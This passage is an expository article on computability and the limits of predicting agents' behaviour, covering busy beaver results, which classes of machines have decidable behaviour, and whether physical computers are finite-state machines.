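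A table with the right answer for every five-state machine always existed, because there are finitely many such machines. The achievement was finding out which table is right. Coq can check the whole proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, and a reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121-line file that states the result. Contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, in July 2026 with help from the AI model Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the busy beaver community's monthly newsletter.

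### Six states and more

For six states, the same enumeration produces about 33 billion machines. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,303 of them as still unsettled, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted only once. The second count was 964 on 8 September and 797 at the end of that month. According to BusyBeaverWiki's September newsletter, AI solvers were responsible for much of the progress.

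Some of the remaining machines may stay undecided for a long time because whether they halt depends on a mathematical problem that looks very hard. The community calls these machines Cryptids, and the best known is Antihydra. Its calculation starts with the number 8 and a tally of zero. If the current number x is even, the tally rises by 2 and x becomes 3x/2. If x is odd, the tally falls by 1 and x becomes (3x − 1)/2. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, and after these five steps the tally is 7. Antihydra halts if and only if the tally ever drops below zero.

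Antihydra almost certainly never halts. If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, the tally would rise by half a point per step on average, and the chance of it ever falling n points below its current level would be about 0.618 to the power n. The tally is already above a billion, and on this basis Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that Antihydra ever halts at about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. But the numbers come from a fixed rule, not coin tosses, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can give a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably never halt.

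Antihydra also shows that one can understand how a program works without being able to predict what it will eventually do. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used a system based on Google's Gemini models to look for similar machines. For eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, the system found short arithmetic rules like Antihydra's and proved in Lean that they describe the machines exactly. Whether any of the eleven halts is still unknown. The community recognised 18 six-state Cryptids in August 2026, and Dos Santos and colleagues propose adding these eleven. Their definition of a Cryptid is broader, however, because it does not require the arithmetic problem to be hard.

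Larger machines can encode famous open problems. A 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) requires settling the conjecture. With still more states, a machine can search through the theorems of ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

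*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit Turing machine that never halts but can't be proved never to halt in standard set theory. The machine has 7,910 states. The record for the fewest states was 432 in August 2025 and fell quickly in October 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, which is not peer-reviewed, lists a 215-state machine dated 21 October, with a Rocq file to verify it. The smallest number of states at which ZF can't determine the busy beaver value is therefore between 6 and 215. Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, suggested that it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9.

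### Almost all machines

We can also measure a prediction method by the share of all programs it settles. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) presents a fast algorithm that settles halting for almost all Turing machines of a certain type, meaning that the share of n-state machines on which it works approaches 100% as n grows.

In this model the tape has a left end, and the head starts there. If the head moves left from the first square, it falls off and the computation stops, but this doesn't count as halting. The algorithm runs a machine until it halts, its head falls off, or it returns to a state it has already been in. The algorithm gives the answer in the first two cases and stops without one in the third. For a machine with n states, this takes at most n steps.

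The algorithm nearly always succeeds because a random machine with very many states keeps entering new ones for a long time. Each new state's rule is equally likely to move the head left or right, whatever the machine has done so far. The head therefore moves like a random walk. A random walk that starts at the end of a one-way tape eventually falls off with probability 1, and half of all machines fall off at the first step.

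The proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head then has no end to fall off. For this case, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee only a much weaker result, that about 13.5% of large machines never halt because they have no rule that leads to the halting state. They left open whether the stronger result holds. They also warn that statements about "almost all" programs can depend on trivial conventions. For instance, most strings of characters are not valid C++ programs, so if strings with syntax errors counted as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program would be easy to predict.

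This algorithm gives answers only for machines that do very little, and designed agents are not random rule tables. A machine with n states that takes more than n steps must enter some state twice, and the algorithm then stops without an answer. It therefore fails on any agent that reads a history of play longer than the agent's number of states.

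## Which restricted classes of machines can be predicted?

Rice's theorem applies when the agent could be any program. If we know that the agent belongs to a restricted class, a single method may be able to predict every agent in that class. The table below lists the answers to four questions for seven classes, ordered roughly from the weakest machines to the strongest. All the machines are deterministic and can return only the actions C and D.

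| Class | What does it do on this input? | Does it ever defect? | Does it always cooperate? | Do two machines behave alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Pushdown automata | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Linear bounded automata | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Clocked machines | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
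| Loop programs | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Total programs | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Unrestricted Turing machines | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

"Ever" and "always" here range over all possible inputs. For an agent that always answers, "ever defects" is simply the opposite of "always cooperates".

### Finite automata and pushdown automata

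A finite automaton, or finite-state machine, has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its next state. In a repeated game, the input can be the opponent's past moves, and each state is labelled with the move the agent makes there. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states. An agent that defects only when the opponent has just defected ten times in a row needs eleven states to count consecutive defections from zero to ten.

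A search of an automaton's states can determine whether it ever defects. The search marks the starting state, then every state that one more move by the opponent can lead to, and so on until there are no new states to mark. The automaton defects on some history if and only if one of the marked states has the label D. The shortest route to a state never repeats a state, so an automaton with q states that ever defects does so on some history of fewer than q rounds. For the eleven-state agent, the shortest such history is ten rounds, the maximum possible. Two automata can be compared by running them side by side and treating each pair of states as one state of a larger automaton. They behave alike if and only if the two labels match in every pair they can reach.

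We can find out whether an agent ever defects without seeing its code, as long as we can restart it and know an upper limit on its number of states. If it has at most q states, we only need to test it on every history of fewer than q rounds.

A pushdown automaton also has a stack, which can grow without limit but gives access only to the item on top. An agent with a stack can defect whenever its opponent has defected more often than cooperated, by keeping the surplus on the stack. No finite automaton can do this, because the surplus can be any size.

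A pushdown automaton has infinitely many configurations, so an algorithm that marks them one by one might never finish. But for each pair of states and each stack symbol, an algorithm can work out whether the machine can start in the first state with that symbol on top of the stack and be in the second just after removing it. There are finitely many such facts, and those about long runs follow from those about shorter ones. Together they determine which states the machine can reach, and so whether it ever defects.

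Deciding whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same inputs is much harder than deciding it for two finite automata. Running them side by side takes two stacks, and a machine with two stacks can do anything a Turing machine can, since one stack can hold the tape to the left of the head and the other the tape to the right. The problem was open for about thirty years before Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is decidable.

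That result depends on the machines being deterministic. Suppose a pushdown automaton's rules sometimes allow several moves, and it cooperates if at least one sequence of moves leads to C. An algorithm can still decide whether it ever cooperates, but not whether it always does. For any Turing machine M, we can build such an automaton that cooperates on every text except a complete, correct record of M running until it halts. The automaton guesses where the record contains a mistake and uses its stack to compare the two configurations at that point. Every second configuration in the record is written backwards, because items come off a stack in reverse order. The automaton therefore cooperates on every input if and only if M never halts.

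### Limits that grow with the input

A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can use only the part of the tape that holds its input. With q states, k symbols and an input of n squares, it has q × n × kⁿ possible configurations. For ten states, two symbols and twenty squares, that is about 210 million. If the machine runs for more steps than this, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will never stop. A predictor can therefore run it for that many steps and then report either the machine's action or that it will never answer.

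A clocked machine has a built-in step limit and returns a default answer when it reaches the limit:

```
def clocked(situation):
    limit = len(situation) ** 3 + 1000
    return run_for(limit, agent, situation, default="C")
```

The limit here is a polynomial in the length of the input. Every function that some program computes in polynomial time also has a clocked program, because we can add a clock generous enough never to interrupt the original. To predict a clocked machine's action, one runs it until it answers or the clock runs out. (Nobody knows whether linear bounded automata can compute everything that polynomially clocked machines can, or the reverse, so the order of these two rows in the table is arbitrary.)

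Whether an agent ever defects is undecidable under either kind of limit. The proof uses Sleeper, the agent that runs a hidden program for as many steps as there have been rounds and defects once the program has halted. Suppose the program is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape. If it is the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, Sleeper cooperates for that many rounds and then defects forever. If it is Antihydra, nobody knows whether Sleeper ever defects, because nobody knows whether Antihydra halts.

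Sleeper needs little memory or time. After n rounds, its input is n symbols long, and M can move at most n squares from its starting point in n steps. A linear bounded automaton has room for both the history and M's tape if it uses a larger alphabet, so that each square can hold part of each. Simulating n steps of M takes polynomial time, so Sleeper can also be a clocked machine whose clock never interrupts it.

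No algorithm can decide for every linear bounded automaton, or for every clocked machine, whether it ever defects, because Sleeper defects in some round if and only if M halts. The halting problem is undecidable even when M starts on a blank tape, because a machine can begin by writing whatever input it needs. Whether two agents behave the same way is also undecidable, because Sleeper behaves like ALWAYS_C if and only if M never halts.

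So a guarantee that an agent always answers makes its individual actions predictable, but not its policy, meaning its actions on all possible inputs. The guarantee helps more if there are finitely many inputs, because an algorithm can try them all, such as every possible history of a game that is certain to end after a hundred rounds. A time limit that is the same for all inputs has a similar effect. An agent that must answer within 100 steps can read only a bounded part of its input, which makes all four questions decidable. An agent with a fixed amount of memory, as a real computer may have, is a finite automaton, which the next section discusses.

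### Loop programs

Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), described a programming language in which every program halts. Its programs work on registers, each of which holds a whole number of any size. An instruction can set a register to zero, add one to it, copy one register to another, or mark the beginning or end of a loop. This program doubles the number in X:

```
LOOP X
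    X = X + 1
END
```

The value of X when the loop begins sets how many times the program repeats the middle line, even though X grows on each pass. Without this rule the loop would never end. Loop programs can still add, multiply, take powers and find the nth prime. The functions they compute are exactly the primitive recursive functions, which logicians build from very simple functions by combining them and by calculating each value from the previous one.

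We can read a limit on a loop program's running time from its text. Let f₁(x) = 2x, let f₂(x) = 2ˣ, and let f₃(x) be a tower of x twos, so that f₃(4) is 65,536. Each later function's value at x is the result of starting with 1 and applying the previous function x times. Meyer and Ritchie proved that if a program has k instructions and loops nested n deep, its running time is at most the result of starting with the largest input and applying fₙ k times. This limit is usually far too large to be useful in practice. For any x above 2, a program that took f₇(x) steps would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way.

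Sleeper can also be written as a loop program, with one loop that runs once per round of history and carries out one step of M each time. So no algorithm can decide whether a loop program ever defects, even though the program's text limits how long each answer can take. No computable function of a loop program's length limits the wait for its first defection, either. If one did, we could test Sleeper for that many rounds and find out whether M halts.

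Matos (2016) compared the degrees of undecidability of the undecidable questions in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* and found that some are easier when programs are guaranteed to halt. A halting oracle would settle all four questions about loop programs. For example, to find out whether two loop programs behave alike, we could write a program that searches for an input on which they differ, then use the oracle to check whether the search halts. A halting oracle isn't always enough to answer this question for unrestricted programs.

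### Total programs in general

The table's row for total programs covers every agent that always halts, written in any language. The predictor only has to work for these programs, and it can predict any single action by running the agent. In the late 1950s, Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Tseitin, proved that a method for deciding behavioural properties of total programs can't do much more than run them.

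Suppose an algorithm D correctly decides some behavioural property of every total program, and the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theorem states that for each total program f there is a number N such that D gives the same answer for every total program that agrees with f on the first N inputs. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every total program, whether it always cooperates, because for any N there is a total program that cooperates on the first N inputs and defects on the next.

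The number of values we need to check, N, can depend on the function f. Matos (2015), in *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primitive recursive functions*, gives the example of asking whether f(1), ..., f(n) are all prime, where f has whole-number values and n = f(0). We can decide this for any program that halts on every input, but we have to compute f(0) to know how many more values to check.

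The proof uses programs that obtain their own text. Suppose f has the property but the theorem fails for f. Then for every N, some total program g agrees with f on the first N inputs but lacks the property.

We first show that we can choose g to return C on all but finitely many inputs. Given any g, write a program q that copies g on the first N inputs. On each later input n, q runs D on q's own text for n steps. If D has output "no" by then, q returns C, and otherwise q copies g. If D never output "no", q would behave like g and so lack the property, and D would be wrong about a total program. So D does output "no", and because q is total, q does lack the property. We can therefore use q in place of g.

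A program that returns C on all but finitely many inputs amounts to a finite table of exceptions, so an algorithm can list all such programs. We can then write a program p that, on input n, runs D on p's own text for n steps. If D has not returned "yes" within those steps, p copies f. If D returned "yes" after t steps, p searches the list for a program that agrees with f on the first t inputs and for which D returns "no". The search succeeds by assumption, and p copies the program it finds.

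If D never answers "yes", p behaves like f and has the property, so D fails on p. If D answers "yes" after t steps, p copies f on the first t inputs and the program from the list on the rest. Since that program agrees with f on the first t inputs, p behaves exactly like the listed program and lacks the property, so D is wrong again. If f lacks the property, the same argument works with "yes" and "no" swapped.

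### Does reading the code reveal more than testing?

The theorem implies that, for total programs, an algorithm that reads an agent's code can decide no more behavioural properties than one that can only test the agent on inputs of its choice. Mathieu Hoyrup disproved Matos's conjecture that the same is true of loop programs, using a counterexample that relies on the length of the program.

Some agents ignore their opponents and play a fixed sequence of moves. Such an agent is called *compressible* here if, for every n, some loop program of at most 1,000 + √n characters reproduces its first n moves. Compressibility is a behavioural property because it depends only on the moves.

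An algorithm can decide from the agent's code whether the agent is compressible. If the agent is a loop program of L characters, its own code reproduces its first n moves for every n, so the condition holds whenever 1,000 + √n is at least L. Only finitely many values of n remain. For each of these, the algorithm can run every loop program of the permitted length, since all of them halt, and check whether any reproduces the agent's first n moves.

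Someone who sees only the agent's moves can never confirm that it is compressible. After any number of moves, the agent might continue so irregularly that no permitted program reproduces the sequence, because there are far fewer short programs than long sequences of moves. The method of reading the code doesn't work for total programs in general, because no algorithm can identify which programs of a given length are total.

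Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, proved that the only help an agent's code gives beyond testing is an upper limit on program length. If an algorithm can confirm a behavioural property by reading the code, another can confirm it by testing the agent, given an upper limit on the length of some program for the agent. There are finitely many programs within the limit. The second algorithm applies the code-reading method to all of them while it tests the agent, and it eliminates each program that gives a different answer from the agent. If the agent has the property, the algorithm eventually eliminates or confirms every program and answers "yes". If the agent lacks the property, its own program is never eliminated or confirmed, so the algorithm never answers.

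This holds for any class of total programs that an algorithm can list, including polynomially clocked machines and programs that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove total. Hoyrup showed that, for all these classes, every property an algorithm can confirm can be built from two kinds of basic property. One is giving a particular list of answers on the first few inputs. The other is being compressible at some computable rate, where the limit on program length may grow faster or slower than in the example above.

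### Can a predictor belong to the class it predicts?

Some behavioural properties of clocked machines are decidable, but a polynomially clocked machine may be unable to decide them. Kozen's *Indexings of subrecursive classes* (1980) studies programming languages that can express only a limited class of functions. According to Bhaskar's *Indexed complexity classes* (2022), Kozen's axioms require that the language make it possible to build programs with any chosen constant output, run one program on the output of another, and run two programs on the same input and return both results. These axioms imply a version of Kleene's recursion theorem and an abstract form of Rice's theorem.

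A version of the self-referential proof of Rice's theorem shows that no polynomial-time program can predict every polynomially clocked agent. Suppose a polynomial-time program could decide, for every such agent, whether it returns C to ALWAYS_D. We could then write an agent that obtains its own text, runs the decider on it and does the opposite of what the decider predicts. This agent also runs in polynomial time, so it has a clocked version, and the decider is wrong about it. A predictor can still settle the question by running the agent, but no single polynomial bounds the time this takes for all agents, because their clocks can use any polynomial.

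Memory can also limit prediction. The blog post *Cornell CS at 50* (2014) describes another of Kozen's theorems, about clocks that work by marking nᵏ squares of tape. If the language can also join any two programs without increasing their length by more than a constant factor, a program that simulates every machine in the class needs more than polynomial memory.

### No list of all the total programs

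Every class of always-halting agents that an algorithm can check leaves some always-halting agents out. The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose that an algorithm lists total programs p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and that the list contains at least one program for every total computable function. Consider this agent, whose input is a whole number:

```
def missing(n):
    p = program_on_list(n)
    if run(p, n) == "C":
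        return "D"
    return "C"
```

This agent always answers, because producing the nth program takes finitely many steps and every program on the list halts. But it gives a different answer from p₀ on input 0, from p₁ on input 1, and so on. It therefore behaves differently from every program on the list, which contradicts the assumption. If we add it to the list, the same construction produces another missing agent.

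If an algorithm can check whether a program belongs to a class, it can also list the class by going through all possible texts and keeping those that pass. So Coq's type system, which accepts only programs that halt, must leave out some total functions, however its designers extend it. Requiring a proof of termination in Peano arithmetic also leaves some out, because an algorithm can list the proofs. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns made the same point about time limits in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965). For any computable limit, an algorithm can list the sequences that machines can compute within it, so some computable sequence takes longer.

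Loop programs cannot compute every total function. For example, they cannot compute the function that takes a number x and returns fₓ(x), where the functions fₓ are the ones that limit the programs' running time, because it eventually grows faster than any function a loop program can compute. This may matter little in practice. According to Meyer and Ritchie, loop programs can compute every arithmetic function that one is likely to meet outside computability theory.

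### Knowing that an agent belongs to a class

The answers in the table depend on the predictor knowing which class the agent belongs to. Class membership is easy to check if the agent is given as a loop program or a table of states. If the agent is written in a general-purpose language, determining its class may be harder than answering any of the questions in the table. Not even a halting oracle can always determine whether such a program is total. Whether the program behaves like some finite automaton is also undecidable by Rice's theorem, because this is a non-trivial property of its behaviour.

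Outside information about a program can make it predictable. Suppose a program runs a machine M and then returns C (cooperate). Without further information, predicting its action means solving the halting problem for M. But if its author guarantees that it always answers, we know that it always cooperates. If we know that a program behaves like an automaton with at most q states, we can determine whether it ever defects with a finite number of tests, even if nobody can understand its code.

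The same difficulty arises within restricted classes. A loop program may run much faster than one would expect from its nested loops, for instance if it sets a register to zero and then uses it as the count for its outermost loop. An analyser can check for this case, but Meyer and Ritchie proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program with loops nested three or more deep runs within the kind of time limit that applies to programs with one fewer level of nesting. Deterministic pushdown automata are easier, since Stearns proved in 1967 that an algorithm can decide whether a finite automaton could replace a given one.

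Whoever runs an agent can also make it total by imposing a time limit, without reading its code. But the limit may change what the agent does, just as a step limit makes Probe defect against slow cooperators.

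## Are real computers finite-state machines?

A Turing machine never runs out of tape, but every real computer has limited memory. If a device has a fixed amount of memory and nothing outside affects it, a single method can always determine whether any program running on it will halt. How useful this is depends on whether real computers are like this and on how much memory they have.

### Counting configurations

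Suppose a device stores n bits, counting everything that affects its next step: the working memory, the processor's registers, the record of which instruction comes next, and the program itself if the device can overwrite it. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the device has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If the device is deterministic and closed, meaning that it receives no input, each configuration determines the next.

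If the device hasn't halted after 2ⁿ steps, it has gone through 2ⁿ + 1 configurations, counting the first. Only 2ⁿ of these can be different, so at least one has occurred twice. Whatever followed it the first time must follow it again, so the device will repeat the same loop forever. The device therefore either halts within 2ⁿ steps or never halts.

A three-bit device is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its bits represent a number x from 0 to 7. At each step, the device replaces x with the remainder when x² + x + 2 is divided by 8, and it halts when x is 0.

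| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Next x** | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the device starts at 7, it moves to 2 and then to 0, where it halts. If it starts at 1, it moves to 4, then to 6, then back to 4. Since 4 led to 6 before, the device will alternate between 4 and 6 forever. The same check for the other starting values shows that it also halts from 2 and 5 and never halts from 3, 4 or 6.

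A predictor could detect loops by listing every configuration it has seen, but the list might become enormous. A method usually credited to Robert Floyd avoids this by running two copies of the device, one at twice the speed of the other. If the device halts, the fast copy halts. If the device enters a loop, the two copies eventually have the same configuration at the same moment. Starting from 1, the slow copy moves to 4 and then 6, while the fast copy, which takes two steps per round, is at 6 after both rounds, so they match after the second. The method needs little more than twice the memory of the device it predicts.

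That extra memory also keeps Contrary, the program that does the opposite of what a halting-checker predicts, from refuting this method. Contrary contains the checker, and a checker that runs two copies of an n-bit device needs more than n bits. Contrary therefore needs more than n bits too, but the checker only has to be right about n-bit devices.

Marvin Minsky gave the counting argument in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967). He wrote that a finite-state machine "left completely to itself" eventually falls into a repeating pattern no longer than its number of states. He also warned that arguments from mere finiteness "may not carry a great deal of significance", because the numbers are so large. A machine with a million two-state parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, which is a 1 followed by about 300,000 zeros. Minsky wrote that even if the machine ran at the frequency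 of cosmic rays, it would take vastly longer to go through them all than galaxies take to evolve.

His point holds even for a much smaller memory. One kibibyte (1 KiB) is 8,192 bits, enough for about 170 words of English. A device with this much memory has 2⁸¹⁹² configurations, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. If it treats its whole memory as one number and keeps adding 1, it goes through every configuration before it repeats. Most useful programs halt or loop far sooner, but programs that don't count can also run for a very long time. If one picked each configuration's successor at random, the first repeat would typically come after about 10¹²³³ steps.

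### Physical limits on memory and speed

The counting argument assumes that memory is finite, and there are physical reasons to think that any limited region can hold only a finite amount. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the entropy of a physical system, which also limits the information it can hold. For a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the limit is 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He argued that if a system could exceed this limit, dropping it into a black hole would reduce total entropy. The limit assumes that the system is isolated and that its own gravity is weak. For one kilogram of matter inside a sphere of radius ten centimetres, it is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

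Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to move to a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the present one. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second. The limit assumes only standard quantum mechanics and that each operation moves the system to a distinguishable state. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the limit, because each processor then has less energy and must run more slowly.

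In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated that these principles would allow an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre to perform 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. The memory figure is far below Bekenstein's limit because it is the entropy of matter and radiation at that energy and volume, not the maximum for every possible system.

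These figures assume that the laptop converts its entire mass into energy for computing, and that its designers can control its exact state and insulate it from everything else. Lloyd concedes that such control would be difficult. A conventional laptop falls far short of the limit because nearly all its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles and it uses billions of electrons to store one bit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravitational effects lower the limit to about 10⁴⁷ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer compressed into a black hole.

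Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter within our horizon can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. The calculation uses the standard Big Bang model, with an age of about 10¹⁰ years and an average density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, and ignores factors of less than about ten. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to about 10¹²⁰, but that figure is provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity.

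A device with 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ configurations, which is more than the whole universe could have stepped through so far, by Lloyd's estimate.

However, the estimate covers only the past. The number of possible operations grows with the square of the universe's age, because more matter comes into view. The physical limits therefore show that every computer so far has been finite, and that any computer with limited size and energy must be. They leave open whether someone could keep adding memory forever. Smith, in a paper on whether a Turing machine can physically exist, points out that such a machine would need infinite memory and infinitely many steps, so the question is partly whether the laws of physics permit immortality.

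The limits on memory apply to the number of states that a measurement can distinguish. A quantum device can also be in a weighted combination of these states, and the weights vary continuously, so a quantum computer with finitely many parts is not literally a finite-state machine. Still, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can calculate the probabilities of the quantum computer's outputs after any given number of steps, to any desired accuracy.

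### Devices that can get more storage

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described computers as both finite and infinite. He classed digital computers as "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another, and estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ states. He wrote that one can predict everything such a machine will do from its table of states, starting state and inputs, and that another digital computer can make the prediction if it is fast enough and has enough storage. He also allowed for computers with an unlimited store, in which only a finite part would exist at any time and people would add more as required.

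John Hopcroft, Rajeev Motwani and Jeffrey Ullman prefer the second description in their widely used textbook, and call treating computers as finite automata "unproductive". They suggest that a program that runs out of memory can print a request for someone to replace the full disk with an empty one. E. G. Daylight objects in a blog post that this models a computer together with a human being. Daylight argues that an engineer who wants to know about the computer alone should use a weaker model, and suggests the linear bounded automaton, whose halting problem is decidable.

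Each side is right about the device it has in mind. With a fixed set of disks, the counting argument applies to the computer and the disks together. With an endless supply of empty disks, n has no fixed value, so the argument doesn't apply. The computer itself can then be very simple. According to *Minsky Did Theory (2009)*, Minsky proved that a finite-state device with two unlimited counters can compute whatever a Turing machine can. The device only needs to add one to a counter, subtract one, and check whether the counter is at zero.

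The proof uses the fact that two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape. A stack of binary digits can be read as a whole number, and putting a digit on top doubles the number and adds 0 or 1. Two counters can therefore hold the two stacks, with a third for the arithmetic. To reduce three counters to two, Minsky stored the three values a, b and c as the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ. Adding one to a then means doubling this number, and subtracting one from b means dividing it by 3, with the second counter used for the arithmetic. An agent with a tiny fixed memory could in principle use the positions of two stones on an endless road as its counters. The agent by itself would be a finite-state machine, but whether it ever stopped moving the stones could depend on the answer to any halting question.

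Interaction brings undecidability back only if the environment can store an unlimited amount. If an agent with n bits exchanges messages with a closed environment that has m bits, the two together form a closed device with at most 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ configurations. The Internet's storage is limited, but O'Reilly's *Computer Science* notes that the Internet makes a computer's memory nearly limitless in practice. The textbook also states that a finite automaton can simulate a computer with a gigabyte of memory, though it would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states.

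A predictor that can't see an agent's environment can't infer from a repeated configuration that the agent is looping, even if the environment is finite. The agent may receive a different input the second time and do something new. The predictor can instead treat the agent as a finite automaton and search its states, as the last section described. This determines whether some sequence of inputs would make the agent defect, but not whether the environment will ever supply that sequence. Even without such inputs, real hardware is never perfectly closed, since heat or radiation occasionally flips a bit.

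### Programs and state tables

A program may explain even a closed computer's behaviour better than a table of its states does. The table for a device with 1 KiB of memory would have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ rows, too many to write down, while the program might take ten lines.

Nobody knows whether Antihydra, the six-state machine that keeps multiplying a number by about one and a half, ever halts. On a closed computer with 1 KiB of memory, the corresponding question is easy, because the number outgrows the memory after about 14,000 multiplications. By then the program has either halted or run out of room. If it runs out of room, the computer might stop with an error or drop the digits that don't fit, depending on the hardware.

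People who ask whether Antihydra halts want to know whether its tally ever falls below zero, not about the finite machine running it. The same short rule explains what a small computer and a large one both do until their memories fill up. The two computers' state tables would have different numbers of rows, and the tables alone wouldn't show that both were running the same calculation. Similarly, the proof that Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor covers numbers of any size, so we can trust the algorithm on computers that nobody has built yet.

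A Turing machine has unlimited memory, so it doesn't model what happens when memory runs out, and a program that controls an aircraft can fail at that point. Daylight thinks neither the Turing machine nor the finite-state machine is the better model in general, because the choice depends on the engineering task.

The finite-state machine is also an idealisation. *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory* (Shores, 2009) quotes Minsky as calling such machines "highly idealized", since they move in separate steps "between which nothing happens". Turing wrote that strictly speaking there are no discrete-state machines, because everything moves continuously. Treating a light switch as always either on or off is a convenient fiction. Computers can be treated the same way because their designers keep the states far enough apart that small disturbances don't build up. Such disturbances often do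 build up in the rest of nature, and Turing's example was that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills someone a year later.

### Undecidable questions in physics

If physical quantities are continuous, a finite object might hold an unlimited amount of information. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that, in an idealised model, a single particle moving through a three-dimensional landscape of forces can simulate a Turing machine. The digits of one coordinate can encode the tape to the left of the machine's head, and the digits of another can encode the tape to the right. Shifting the head by one square multiplies one number and divides the other, which the motion can do by stretching space in one direction and squeezing it in another. Whether the particle ever enters a particular region can then depend on whether the Turing machine halts.

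Moore's system is unpredictable in a stronger sense than ordinary chaotic systems, where long-range forecasts fail because small errors in the starting position grow. No algorithm can answer every question about the long-run behavior of Moore's system, even if it has the exact starting position. *Classical Billiards Can Compute* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) extends the idea to a ball that bounces off the walls of a table.

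The construction works only if the coordinates have infinitely many meaningful digits. If random jostling blurs every digit after the fiftieth, the coordinates can encode only a short stretch of tape. Bekenstein's limit also implies that a particle with finite energy in a finite region can't store infinitely many digits. So Moore's result applies to the equations of classical mechanics, but probably not to any actual particle.

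In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a result that relies on infinite size instead of infinite precision. A material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. They used an idealised model of a material, a flat grid of atoms each interacting only with its neighbours, and asked whether a gap remains as the grid grows without limit. They designed interactions for which the answer depends on whether a given Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can decide from a description of the interactions whether such a material has a gap.

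An algorithm can calculate the gap for a grid of any particular size as accurately as required. But a material of this kind can appear to have no gap at every size anyone has calculated and then turn out to have one at a larger size, or the reverse, and no computable formula gives a size at which it is safe to stop checking. The same problem arises when someone tests the agent Sleeper over more and more rounds, because Sleeper cooperates until its hidden program halts.

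### Machines that finish infinitely many steps

Some hypothetical devices could compute things that Turing machines cannot. Steinhart (2007), in *Infinitely Complex Machines*, discusses the accelerating Turing machine, which performs each operation twice as fast as the one before. If the first step takes one second, the second takes half a second and the third a quarter, so the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could determine whether a program halts by simulating the program and switching on a lamp if it stopped. If the lamp were still dark after two seconds, that would mean the program never halts.

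Steinhart considers accelerating machines, which complete each step in half the time of the previous one, worth studying as upper bounds on finite machines, whether or not our universe contains any. The Margolus-Levitin theorem is a strong reason to think it doesn't. The theorem limits a computer's speed in proportion to its energy, so an accelerating machine would need twice as much energy for each new step. If the first step took one second, the 170th would be too fast for Lloyd's theoretical one-kilogram laptop.

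Relativistic hypercomputation is a proposal to give a computer unlimited time to run without speeding it up. Mark Hogarth, and later Gábor Etesi and István Németi, pointed out that in some solutions of Einstein's equations, one observer can receive signals from any point in another's infinite future within a finite time. In Etesi and Németi's version, a computer runs a program outside a rotating black hole while its owner falls in. The computer sends a signal if the program halts. If the owner crosses a certain boundary inside the black hole without receiving the signal, the program never halts.

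Nobody has built such a system or shown that it is physically possible. The computer would have to run forever and might need unlimited memory, and the owner would have to detect a single signal from an arbitrarily distant future. Physicists also expect black holes to evaporate eventually, and the region inside where the owner would get the answer may be unstable.

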